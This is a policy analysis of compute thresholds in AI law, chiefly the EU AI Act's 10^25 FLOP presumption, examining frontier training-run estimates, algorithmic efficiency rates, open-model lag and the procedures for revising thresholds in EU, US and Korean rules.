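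More compute doesn't have to mean larger final training runs, though. A March 2026 analysis in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* finds that final runs take only a minority of developers' research spending on compute, with the rest going to uses such as experiments. Longer runs can make up the difference only for a short time. Training time has grown about 1.4-fold a year, and Epoch AI expects it to reach about nine months around 2027, after which waiting for better chips and methods makes more sense than continuing to train.

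The forecast for 10^25 FLOP seems more reliable than the one for 10^26. A slowdown at the frontier would delay many models that would otherwise pass 10^26 FLOP, but it would hardly affect the much larger group of developers who can already afford to train models above 10^25 FLOP.

### Locating the frontier

A frontier-linked threshold depends on the size of the largest training run, for which there is no longer a reliable public figure. Inflection-2, from 2023, is still the only model on the institute's list whose figure is marked as taken directly from the developer's announcement. Epoch AI notes that frontier developers have tended to publish fewer training details in recent years.

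There seems to be no public compute estimate for the leading closed models of 2026. GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 are very likely above 10^25 FLOP, but neither is on the institute's list of models over that threshold, even though in September the institute measured how quickly both respond to long inputs.

The threshold depends heavily on how large the largest training run is now. If Grok 4 is still the largest, the threshold is a tenth of its compute, or 5 × 10^25. If the largest run has instead grown fivefold a year since Grok 4, it would have reached about 3.3 × 10^27 by September 2026, and the threshold would be 3.3 × 10^26. Of the models with a public estimate, the lower threshold clearly covers five and the higher one covers only Grok-3 and Grok 4. Claude Sonnet 4, at an estimated 5.0 × 10^25, would be exactly at the lower threshold, but the institute calls that estimate speculative.

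Regulators can get better figures on training compute than the public can. Providers already have to notify the European Commission when a model meets the EU threshold, and the Commission could ask for the exact amount of compute used. It would still need a rule for models that aren't sold in Europe or that a company keeps for its own use. Excluding these models could put the official frontier well below the real one, but including them would make some providers' obligations depend on a competitor's confidential information.

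Even with perfect disclosure, the newest model may not be the largest. Each new GPT model had taken far more compute than the last until GPT-5, released in August 2025. Transformer reports the institute's estimate that GPT-5 took less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. The main reason was that OpenAI could get similar gains more cheaply from post-training, the further training that follows the main run, and so release a better model without waiting for new data centres.

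The institute estimates that GPT-4.5 took 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP to train. If GPT-5 took about a quarter less, it used less than a tenth of Grok 4's training compute, and a frontier-linked threshold set at that level would have exempted GPT-5 while covering the older model it improved on. Counting post-training compute might bring GPT-5 back above the threshold. The rule would therefore have to define training compute precisely, as developers are moving more of it into the later stages of training.

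Grok 4 took more compute than any other known model, but testers didn't find it markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology suggested that xAI had "kind of tried to brute force their way to a result". An inefficient run like this raises a frontier-linked threshold for everyone, which most benefits developers who get the same capability from less compute.

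## Measurements of efficiency: what a given amount of training compute can do

Developers keep improving their methods and data, so training with 10^25 operations produces a more capable model every year. Published estimates of this gain in efficiency mostly range from about 3-fold to 60-fold a year. Even at a 3-fold annual gain, a developer in 2026 could match a 2023 model with less than a twentieth of the compute. The Chinese company DeepSeek has released a series of models that appear to be below the EU threshold but score higher than GPT-4, which is above it. The largest developers still reach new capabilities first, but the best freely downloadable models follow within months.

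### How to measure algorithmic progress

To measure efficiency, a researcher needs to know each model's release date, training compute and performance. The simplest method is to pick a test score and find the least training compute used by any model that had reached it by each date. If that minimum was 10^25 FLOP one year and 2 × 10^24 FLOP the next, efficiency rose fivefold.

Performance is hard to track over several years because most tests soon become too easy. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got around this by combining 38 tests of 179 models into a single capability scale, on which GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. They then assumed that

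capability = k × ln(training compute) + b,

where k is how much extra compute helps and b is the quality of the methods and data.

The estimate of k comes from three families of Meta's Llama models. The models in a family share the same methods and data but differ in size, so compute should explain the differences in their scores. The average k was 0.168. Subtracting the effect of compute from every model's score leaves b, which rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models. A year of better methods and data therefore raised scores as much as multiplying compute by e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6.

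The 6 in the formula is much less certain than it looks. The two older Llama families give 4-fold and 5-fold, while Llama 3.1 gives 20-fold. The researchers distrusted the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to drop it, so their full range runs from 1-fold (no progress) to 50-fold.

### Why the estimates differ so much

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) gives an older and lower estimate. Using more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023 on two text-prediction tests, it found that the compute needed for a given result halved about every eight months, which means efficiency grew just under 3-fold a year. The estimate covers only pretraining, and its data end before developers began to train models to reason at length.

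The highest figure comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. The paper applies the simple method to models from 2023 to 2025 at twelve levels of capability. The results range from 2-fold a year at one level to about 30,000-fold at another. The median is 16-fold, and an average with subjective weights is almost 60-fold.

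A spread from 2 to 30,000 casts doubt on the method. One commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* attributed the high numbers to two inefficient models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok-3. The author reran the analysis without them and still got a median of 16-fold and an average of 44-fold. The commenter conceded the point and forecast a roughly 13-fold fall over the following year on the same measure. Other objections are that developers may tune newer models to do well on well-known tests, and that newer models often do more computing each time they answer.

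Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. MIRI's figure measures catching up, or how quickly others can repeat what a model has already done. Catching up should be faster than progress at the frontier, because a follower knows that the goal is achievable and can often learn from the first model's outputs. The rate of catching up is the relevant one for a threshold meant to keep covering the same capability.

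Epoch AI's newsletter essay *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews these estimates. Its author, who worked on several of them, guesses that efficiency improves 10-fold a year, with an 80% range of 2-fold to 50-fold, and calls the evidence "pretty shoddy". Comparing two models released close together can give a misleading rate. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the compute. Extrapolating from those two models gives a gain of 5^12, or about 240 million-fold, in a year.

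More recent publications do not agree on a single number. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert assessment written for governments, repeats a range of 2-fold to 6-fold from a 2024 study. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses an estimate of 3.2-fold, with a range of 1.5 to 6.8. This estimate is based on the falling price of running open models at a fixed score on a science test, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware, so it measures the cost of using models more than the cost of training them.

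Efficiency also varies between models. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that the compute needed for a given capability can differ by a factor of up to 61, and attributes much of the variation to developers' proprietary methods. Two models from the same year, both trained with just over 10^25 FLOP, can therefore have very different abilities.

### How quickly the meaning of 10^25 changes

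Suppose a capability took 10^25 FLOP of training compute in 2023. The table shows how much it would take three years later at different rates of efficiency improvement, and how many years would pass before 10^23 FLOP, the Commission's starting point for a general-purpose model, was enough.

| Efficiency gain per year | Compute needed in 2026 (FLOP) | Years until 10^23 is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3.7 × 10^23 | 4.2 |
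| 6-fold | 4.6 × 10^22 | 2.6 |
| 10-fold | 1.0 × 10^22 | 2.0 |
| 16-fold | 2.4 × 10^21 | 1.7 |
| 60-fold | 4.6 × 10^19 | 1.1 |

The last row is hard to believe. An A100 chip at its rated speed would perform 4.6 × 10^19 operations in less than two days, and no known model comes close to matching GPT-4 with so little training compute. A 60-fold rate may describe the first months after a capability appears, but it can't have lasted three years.

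The 3-fold row fits at least one real case. Epoch AI estimates that training took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024. DeepSeek-V3 scores somewhat higher, so the compute needed to match GPT-4 fell at least 6-fold in 21 months, or about 2.8-fold a year. The reduction may be larger, because other developers might have matched GPT-4 with even less.

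A regulator who wanted to keep covering the capabilities of 2023 would have to choose one row of the table. The 3-fold and 6-fold rows differ by a factor of eight by 2026, and the gap doubles every year after that. Lowering the threshold by formula would require a much more precise measurement of the rate than anyone has made.

### Small training runs may gain less

The table also assumes that efficiency improves at the same rate for small and large runs. Ho and colleagues made this assumption in 2025 because they didn't have enough data to test it. The main evidence against it comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), in which Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues trained small language models with old and new methods and compared the compute each needed.

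At the smallest scale, all the tested improvements combined gave an efficiency gain of about 8-fold, while the 2024 estimate implies a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. Most of the individual improvements gave less than a twofold gain, and they helped less in combination than separately.

The difference between old and new methods grew with scale, though. The most important change was from the LSTM, an older type of neural network, to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach an easy level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. If that trend continued up to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a large training budget in 2023, the total gain from all improvements would be about 3,400-fold, compared with perhaps only 20-fold at 10^16 FLOP.

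Gundlach and colleagues attribute 88% of the projected gain, measured in orders of magnitude, to the Transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data, both of which help large runs most. They conclude that companies with large computing budgets have gained more from better algorithms than companies with small budgets.

This would slow the decline shown in the table. As the compute needed for a capability falls, developers work at smaller scales, where improvements of this kind help less. Cutting the requirement from 10^25 to 10^24 FLOP could then be much easier than cutting it from 10^23 to 10^22.

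However, the projection extends far beyond the experiments, the largest of which were at least 10,000 times smaller than the runs they are supposed to explain. The researchers also didn't test better training data, which Epoch AI's newsletter essay suggests may account for most of the progress. Developers now filter out poor text and generate artificial examples of the tasks they care about, which might help small models as much as large ones.

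*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that past progress favoured large runs but offers another possible explanation. Developers may have looked for methods that work well at large scale because their budgets were growing. If so, slower growth in compute could lead them to look for methods that help smaller runs, and the compute needed for a given capability might fall faster than the past pattern suggests.

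### What training compute leaves out

Some of the gain in efficiency comes from compute that the usual estimates don't count. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example from 2019, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of its training compute. The usual estimate for a distilled model counts only the small model's own training, not the larger model's.

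Developers can also add reinforcement learning after pretraining. The model attempts many problems, such as mathematics questions with known answers, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Epoch AI's essay cites an estimate that early reasoning models gained as much from this kind of training as they would have from 10 times more pretraining compute. EU law counts the operations used in this training, but there is little public data on them.

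The third omission is the extra computing that reasoning models do each time they answer. A model can be more capable for a user who pays for more of this computing, even though its training compute is unchanged.

*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) compares post-trained models and finds that the best performance at each level of pretraining compute rises fairly steadily with compute. The pattern is less regular for models that have only been pretrained. Pretraining compute therefore gives a regulator some idea of how good a model could be at a given date, though many models fall well short of that.

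### DeepSeek's V3 and R1, and what followed

DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. It made R1 by training the pretrained version of V3 with reinforcement learning, so that the model would reason at length before answering. It also published much smaller models trained on R1's answers.

Epoch AI scores models on its Capabilities Index, which uses the same method as the 2025 paper by Ho and colleagues but with larger numbers.

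| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 133 |
| DeepSeek-R1, updated version | May 2025 | 4.0 × 10^24 | 142 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | 9.7 × 10^24 | none yet in May 2026 |

The updated R1 scored about the same as o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, whose full version had come out five months earlier. Between V3 and V3.2, the estimated compute rose by about a quarter and the score rose by 13 points, compared with a gap of about 8 points between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Such a small increase in compute can't explain much of the 13-point gain. Better data, reinforcement learning and longer reasoning are more likely causes.

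Epoch AI's essay suggests that distillation from American models may have helped DeepSeek catch up with o1, but nobody outside the company knows how much it helped. The EU presumption depends on how much compute DeepSeek used, regardless of where its ideas or data came from.

All four DeepSeek models in the table have estimated training compute below 10^25 FLOP, but V4-Pro could well be above that threshold. Its estimate is only 3% below, which is well within the margin of error, and the institute's figures often omit later training that EU law counts. V3.2 is more clearly below the threshold, since its compute would have to be more than double the estimate to reach it. GPT-4 passed the threshold in 2023 with a score 20 points lower than V3.2's. The Commission could still designate a model like V3.2 for its capabilities, but the model's compute alone wouldn't bring it to the Commission's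 attention.

### Capability scores and danger

These measurements can show roughly how fast a compute threshold loses its original meaning, but not which capabilities are dangerous enough to need a threshold, because the scores combine many ordinary tests, including many on mathematics and reasoning.

Models with the same overall score can have different strengths. In the 2025 paper, Anthropic's Claude models did better than their overall scores predicted on a programming test and worse on a test of recognising places from images. An average doesn't show either difference, and a regulator worried about cyberattacks would care about the programming result but not the image result.

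Specialised models make the problem worse. Pilz and colleagues note that AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 10^20 FLOP to train, a thousandth or less of the compute used for GPT-3 in the same year. They expect most dangerous capabilities to appear first in large general-purpose models, but say that tools like AlphaFold could play an important role in developing biological weapons. A threshold of 10^25 FLOP would miss such a tool in any year, and so would one adjusted for algorithmic progress.

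It is also unclear whether the capabilities models had in 2023 are still worth tracking. People have used models at GPT-4's level for more than three years, and the most serious current worries are about much stronger ones. Lowering the threshold to 4 × 10^23 FLOP would keep it at the capability level it originally marked, but might mostly add models that few people now consider dangerous. Before the rate of progress becomes useful, a regulator would have to test models to find out which capability matters and how much compute it took when it first appeared.

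### Why the largest developers meet new dangers first

Pilz and colleagues describe two effects of better efficiency. The access effect is that a given capability gets cheaper, so more developers can reach it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys more capability. This also helps the largest developers, who reach new capabilities while others are still catching up to old ones.

Suppose training a model with one dangerous capability initially takes 10^25 FLOP, and training one with a worse capability takes 10^26. A leading company can afford runs of 3 × 10^25 FLOP, a mid-sized company 3 × 10^24 and a university group 3 × 10^22. Their budgets stay the same, and efficiency triples every year for all three. The leading company has the first capability from the start. The mid-sized company gets it after two years, by which time the leading company has the second capability. The university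 group gets the first capability after six years.

The largest developers have also raised their budgets faster than others and kept many of their methods secret, which lengthens their lead. This lead gives regulators some time to prepare once the first company finds a new danger. That company's stronger models could also help, for example by finding software flaws before attackers with weaker models do. Pilz and colleagues doubt that this would work as well in biology, where a strong model may not find a cure for something that a weaker one helped design.

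The lead shrinks when performance reaches a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so a bigger budget now brings almost no advantage on this task. The lead also matters much less if a developer publishes its model or someone steals it, because others can then use the model without paying to train it.

### How far behind open models are

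Developers commonly publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Epoch AI measured how far the best of these lagged behind the best closed models between January and May 2026. For each day, it found the last date on which the best model in the world was not significantly better than that day's top open model. The average gap was four months, up from three months between 2023 and October 2025.

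Four months is probably too low an estimate of how far open models trail closed ones. The gap grows to six months if the open model must score higher than the older closed one, rather than come statistically close. Open models also tend to do worse on private tests, which their developers can't tune for. *How far behind are open models* finds that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Companies with closed models also sometimes keep their strongest ones unreleased, which hides part of their lead.

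For dangerous capabilities, the best evidence is about hacking. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that the top open model on its cyber index, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier.

As Pilz and colleagues predict, the largest developers reach a capability first and others follow. But both criminals and the university group in the example can download a model with that capability, possibly within seven months of the capability's first appearance. The university group doesn't have to wait the six years until it can afford to train one.

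The model that makes the capability widely available may also have been trained with too little compute to reach a threshold. Kimi K2.5, an open model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2026, scores 148 on the index, about the same as Grok 4 from six months earlier. Epoch AI estimates its training compute at 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, about 1/86 of Grok 4's. That is below the EU's fixed threshold, and further below a frontier-linked threshold set at a tenth of Grok 4's compute.

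## How AI laws provide for changing their thresholds, and what has been changed

The EU's AI Act still uses the threshold of 10^25 operations that negotiators agreed in December 2023. The Act requires the European Commission to update the threshold when necessary, and in July 2025 the Commission was reportedly planning to do so, but no draft seems to have appeared by December 2026. Rules in the United States and South Korea mostly use 10^26. Nobody seems to have revised that number either, partly because two of the American rules ended within fifteen months and a third never became law.

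### Where 10^25 came from

The Commission's original 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no compute threshold. It regulated AI by use, whatever the underlying technology, so software that screens job applicants faced stricter rules than a spam filter. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, while the European Parliament and the Council were still working on the text. According to the Brussels think tank CERRE (2025), lawmakers responded by adding a parallel set of rules for general-purpose models and using training compute to determine which models those rules covered. CERRE considers this a significant departure from the Act's original technology-neutral approach.

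In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding duties for general-purpose models and argued for codes of conduct instead. A compromise was easier if the strictest duties applied to only a few very large models, and a threshold of 10^25 achieved that at the time. After the deal, the Commission said the threshold would cover GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini.

Much of the scientific work came later. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house research service, had advised on the Act since 2020 but began studying the new chapter only after the December deal. According to the editors' note in the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), one clear conclusion of that study was that more research was needed. The threshold therefore seems to describe the frontier in 2023 more than it estimates how much compute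 makes a model dangerous.

### A fixed number for a moving definition

The Act's definition of high-impact capabilities changes as the most advanced models improve, while the threshold for presuming that a model has them stays at 10^25 FLOP. In 2023 the definition and the threshold covered roughly the same few models, but they no longer do. If a mid-sized company releases a model in 2026 that took 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train and is two years behind the leaders, the model is above the threshold but doesn't meet the definition. The company can argue this in its notification, but the Commission then has to decide that case and every similar one individually.

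The European Commission's Q&A, *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, treats the threshold as a way of applying the definition of a systemic-risk model. It says the Commission can update the threshold so that it keeps targeting the leading models as AI advances.

By that standard the threshold is well out of date. In 2023 it was about half of GPT-4's estimated training compute. Half of the estimate for Grok 4, which had the largest known training run, is 2.5 × 10^26 operations, or 25 times the current threshold. The comparison is rough because the definition concerns capabilities, and developers now get more capability from each operation.

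Recital 111 also shows that lawmakers expected the threshold to change. It describes 10^25 as an "initial threshold" that should be adjusted over time and supplemented with benchmarks for what models can do. Under the recital, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, should also consult scientists, industry and civil society. Recitals help courts interpret a law but don't impose duties, so the Commission's obligation depends on Article 51(3).

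### What Article 51(3) requires

Under Article 51(3) of the AI Act, the Commission "shall adopt delegated acts" to amend the thresholds "when necessary, for these thresholds to reflect the state of the art". "Shall" makes this a duty, but "when necessary" lets the Commission judge when the duty arises. The paragraph doesn't specify a deadline, a statistic that would trigger a change, or how large a change should be.

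The Commission can change both the compute threshold and the list of high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, without new legislation, according to a Commission FAQ in a copy hosted by ITM (2025), a German institute for media law. The Commission must review the list every year, but the FAQ mentions no similar timetable for the threshold.

The Commission can add benchmarks and indicators as well as change the existing number, and its questions and answers mention introducing additional thresholds. It could, for example, keep the 10^25 threshold for notification and add a capability test before the full duties apply.

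It is less clear whether the Commission could replace the number with a formula, such as a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run. A delegated act can change only non-essential parts of a law. Moving from 10^25 to 10^26 seems to be within the power to "amend the thresholds", but someone could argue that switching to a formula is a policy choice for Parliament and the Council. No court has ruled on this.

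The Commission excluded the classification threshold from the scope of the companies' code of practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act. Nearly 1,000 organisations and experts took part in drafting the code.

### How a delegated act becomes law

Article 97 sets out the procedure, which would work like this for a new compute threshold:

1. The Commission drafts the change and consults experts from the member states. Parliament and the Council receive the documents at the same time as those experts. The Commission normally also publishes the draft for four weeks of public comment.
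2. The Commission adopts the act and notifies Parliament and the Council.
3. Parliament and the Council have three months to object, and either can extend this by another three. If both confirm earlier that they won't object, the act can take effect sooner.
4. An objection from either one blocks the act. Parliament needs a majority of all its members to object, and the Council needs a qualified majority, which takes account of both the number of countries and their populations. Neither can rewrite the act.
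5. If nobody objects, the new threshold becomes law.

For example, if the Commission started drafting in January 2027 and adopted the act in April, the new threshold would take effect in July, or in October if Parliament or the Council asked for more time. That is fast for legislation but slow compared with the growth of AI training runs. If the largest training run grows fourfold a year, it doubles every six months, so a threshold that was a tenth of the largest run in April could be a twentieth of it by October.

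The Commission's power to change the threshold runs for five years from 1 August 2024. The Commission must report on how it has used the power at least nine months before that term ends, around the start of November 2028. The power then renews automatically for another five years unless Parliament or the Council objects at least three months before it expires. Either can also revoke it at any time, although any threshold already changed would stay changed. If the power ended, only ordinary legislation could change the threshold.

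### The debate since July 2025

In July 2025 the Commission raised a different compute threshold, the one above which a model counts as general-purpose. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final texts, shows that a working paper for public consultation earlier that year had suggested 10^22 FLOP. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports that the final version of 18 July used 10^23 as an "indicative criterion".

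The Commission could make this tenfold change within months because the number is in its own guidelines, which need no approval from Parliament or the Council. But it was correcting a draft after consultation, which is much easier than revising a threshold that companies already have to follow.

Later that month, the systemic-risk threshold seemed to be the next one the Commission would update. It planned to brief the member states on an update at a European AI Board meeting on 18 September, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). The Board brings together representatives of the member states to coordinate how they apply the Act.

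France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies. Mistral, the leading French developer, stood to benefit. Epoch AI estimates that Mistral Large 2 was trained with about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so raising the threshold to 3 × 10^25 would exclude that model but still cover the largest American ones.

According to Bertuzzi, experts including Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited AI researchers and known for warning about AI risk, also supported a revision, combined with a rebuttal mechanism. The Act already lets a provider dispute its classification, so they may have wanted a clearer or easier procedure. Support from both Bengio and governments that wanted lighter rules should have made an update easier, but it is harder to agree on a replacement for 10^25 than to agree that it is outdated.

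In October 2025 the Joint Research Centre published six outside studies on the rules for general-purpose models. In one of them, on compute thresholds, Erben and colleagues recommend using the threshold to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and propose regular reviews by regulators and expert groups. Even by the lower estimate for mid-2025, slightly more than 20 models were above 10^25, so this aim would already have required a higher threshold.

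Nearly two years after the deal, the study's list of unresolved questions still included which models the threshold should cover and when it should change. Erben and colleagues point out that science alone can't answer these questions, because the answers depend on what the law is for. They also think they would have given different advice a year earlier, before reasoning models became common. The study doesn't represent the Commission's position.

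Bertuzzi reported in April 2026 that the Commission still hadn't committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one. He saw the delay as an early test of whether the Act can keep up with the market without becoming unpredictable for companies. Frequent changes would make it harder for a developer planning a training run a year ahead to know which duties will apply. That may be a good reason to announce changes early, but it doesn't explain why the Commission hadn't announced any.

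### What the 2026 amendments left alone

Parliament and the Council amended the AI Act in 2026 but left the threshold unchanged. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, mainly delays the rules for high-risk systems, simplifies some paperwork and bans AI tools that make sexual images of people without their consent. It doesn't amend Article 51, which contains the 10^25 presumption and the wording on updates.

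The regulation replaces parts of Article 97, but the new text still lists Article 51(3) among the Commission's powers, with the same five-year period from August 2024 and the same three months for objections. Lawmakers did not add a deadline for the Commission to use the procedure for changing the threshold.

The EU AI Act does set deadlines elsewhere. For example, the Commission must adopt delegated acts by 2 August 2027 to remove requirements that overlap with other EU safety laws for some high-risk products. Article 51 could have similarly required a decision on the compute threshold by a fixed date.

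In July 2025, Bertuzzi reported that the Commission preferred to keep the 10^25 threshold separate from its wider plans to simplify digital rules, because it could revise the number on its own. Parliament and the Council may simply have left the matter to the Commission, so it would be wrong to conclude that they were satisfied with the number.

Ordinary legislation can also be fast when there is a deadline. The Commission proposed the amendments in November 2025, and they appeared in the Official Journal about eight months later, on 24 July 2026. Without them, many high-risk rules would have started to apply on 2 August. The delegated-act procedure might have taken about as long, so the lack of a quick procedure can't explain why the compute threshold hasn't moved. Unlike the high-risk rules, the threshold had no date by which leaving it unchanged would cause an obvious problem.

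### The Scientific Panel and the start of enforcement

The Act also gives the Commission an expert body, the Scientific Panel, that could advise on the threshold. Its members began two-year terms on 1 June 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. The panel's 60 members include Bengio and Markus Anderljung, lead author of *Frontier AI Regulation*, which suggested a threshold that changes by formula.

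The panel's tasks include advising on how to classify general-purpose models, and its members' expertise includes measuring compute. It can also formally alert the AI Office to a model that may pose a systemic risk, so the Commission can deal with a small but dangerous model without changing the threshold for all models.

The panel doesn't seem to have published any advice on the threshold. The European Commission's page about its work, last updated on 5 November 2026, lists none. The page does list a special meeting on 9 October about incidents in which developers lost control of models, whether people can still monitor what models do, and AI systems that help to improve AI. A proposal to raise the threshold might have been hard to defend while those subjects were on the agenda because it would exempt more models, although the higher threshold would still cover the most advanced ones.

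Keeping the old threshold now has greater consequences, because the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Later that month it requested information about safety and security measures, and by October it was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). The requests don't mean that the companies broke any rules.

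The Commission's earlier questions and answers described systemic-risk models as the work of "a handful of companies". That description isn't directly comparable with the number of companies the Commission wrote to, because it hasn't named them and some may not have a systemic-risk model. But if most of them do, the group is now far larger than the Commission originally described.

Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, defended the Act's ability to keep up with new developments. According to Arab48, she pointed to the panel's recommendations and to guidance for companies on testing their models. Arab48's report mentions no plan to change the threshold.

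If the Commission raised the threshold soon, some providers of older models could avoid compliance work. Models on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, and most of the models on Epoch AI's list above 10^25 date from before August 2025.

*AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the European Parliament's research service updated on 21 October 2026, mentions no change to the threshold. No later draft or adopted delegated act on the threshold seems to be public. This doesn't yet show that the procedure fails, since the duties for general-purpose models began only in August 2025, and Congress took eight years to raise the $50 billion threshold for banks. But a similar delay would matter much more for AI, because training compute grows much faster than bank assets.

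### A formula in the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, has a more precise update clause. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU face extra duties, such as assessing how their services might spread illegal content. Lawmakers chose 45 million because it was about a tenth of the EU's population.

Under Article 33 of that Act, the Commission must change the number by delegated act if the EU's population rises or falls by at least 5% from its 2020 level. The new number must then be

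10% of the EU's population, rounded to the nearest million.

The EU had about 447 million people in 2020, so its population would have to reach about 470 million for the threshold to rise to 47 million users. By January 2025 the population was about 450 million, an increase of less than 1%, so the Commission had no reason to change the threshold.

The thresholds for platforms and AI models have both stayed the same, but for different reasons. The population hasn't changed enough to trigger the platform clause. The AI Act has no such trigger, so the Commission has to decide whether an update is necessary. This makes it harder to show that the Commission has failed to do its duty.

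The platform clause is still weak evidence that formulas work, because the Commission has never had to use it. It keeps the definition of "very large" at a tenth of the population, but it doesn't limit how many platforms qualify. More platforms can reach 45 million users even if the population stays level.

The clause would need changes to work in AI law. If each 5% rise in the compute of the largest training run triggered an update, fourfold annual growth would trigger one about every 13 days, but Parliament and the Council would have months to object to each one. The trigger would have to be much larger, perhaps a tenfold rise, which would take about 20 months at that rate. Lawmakers would also have to state the aim as clearly as they did for platforms, because "the state of the art" in Article 51 is much vaguer than a tenth of the population.

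### Rules that use 10^26

Outside the EU, lawmakers mostly chose a threshold ten times higher. They gave the power to change it to very different bodies.

| Rule | Threshold | Who could change it | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, October 2023 | 10^26 operations | Commerce Department | President Trump revoked the order in January 2025 |
| US AI Diffusion rule, January 2025 | 10^26, with an exemption linked to open models | Commerce Department | The department withdrew the rule in May 2025 |
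| California's SB 1047 | 10^26 and $100 million in compute costs | A state agency, for the compute figure | The governor vetoed the bill in September 2024 |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26, with more duties for developers above $500 million in revenue | The legislature, with yearly advice | First advice due by 1 January 2027 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 and $500 million in revenue | The legislature | Main duties start on 1 January 2027 |
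| South Korea's AI Basic Act | 10^26 and other criteria | The government, by presidential decree | In force since January 2026, with no known change to the number |

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report on very large training runs, including their security measures and safety tests. It set a lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological data such as DNA sequences. Both thresholds were temporary, to be used until the Commerce Department defined the technical conditions, which it was then supposed to update regularly.

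In September 2024 the department proposed detailed reporting rules that kept the 10^26 threshold for models. In the definition of a large computing cluster, the rules would have raised the minimum speed of the connections between machines from 100 to 300 gigabits per second. They were still a proposal when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

The order is poor evidence about whether officials would have kept the threshold up to date. It lasted less than fifteen months, and none of the models on Epoch AI's list from that period exceeded 10^26, so the department had little reason to raise the threshold.

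### The AI Diffusion rule's link to open models

In the last week of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department issued the AI Diffusion rule, which restricted exports of advanced chips and the trained parameters of powerful AI models. Companies would have needed a licence to send the parameters of closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations to many countries.

The department exempted models whose parameters were already public. According to its explanation of the rule, it also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open one. Restricting a model's export achieves little if anyone can download a better one. The minimum was fixed at 10^26, but the rule would have covered fewer of the models above it as open models improved.

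If a closed model had taken 2 × 10^26 operations to train and was stronger than every open model, its developer would have needed an export licence. If another company had then released a stronger open model, the restriction would have ended without a new decision about the threshold. This relative threshold compared closed models with freely available ones rather than with the largest training run.

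The exemption makes sense for export controls, which are meant to keep a capability away from certain countries. It would make less sense for a safety law, because publishing a dangerous model doesn't make a similar closed model safe. Nobody found out how well the exemption worked, because the department announced on 13 May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, that it would withdraw the rule.

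### From required updates to advice in California

SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. It would have covered a newly trained model only if training used more than 10^26 operations and the computing cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. The bill would have adjusted the dollar amount for inflation.

The cost test would have raised the compute needed to qualify as computing prices fell, even if nobody changed the bill. Heim and Koessler's estimate of about $70 million for 10^26 FLOP implies that $100 million bought about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP in 2024. If the price of computing halves every 2.1 years, the same budget buys 2.9 × 10^26 FLOP after 2.1 years and 5.7 × 10^26 after 4.2. Because a model had to pass both tests, the compute needed to qualify would have risen by about 39% a year.

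SB 1047 also had the strongest revision clause of these rules. A state agency would have had to issue regulations updating the compute threshold by January 2027 and every year after that. If it missed the first deadline, the 10^26 threshold would have remained in force until it acted. But the agency couldn't have removed the $100 million test, so it couldn't have extended the law to a dangerous new model that was cheap to train.

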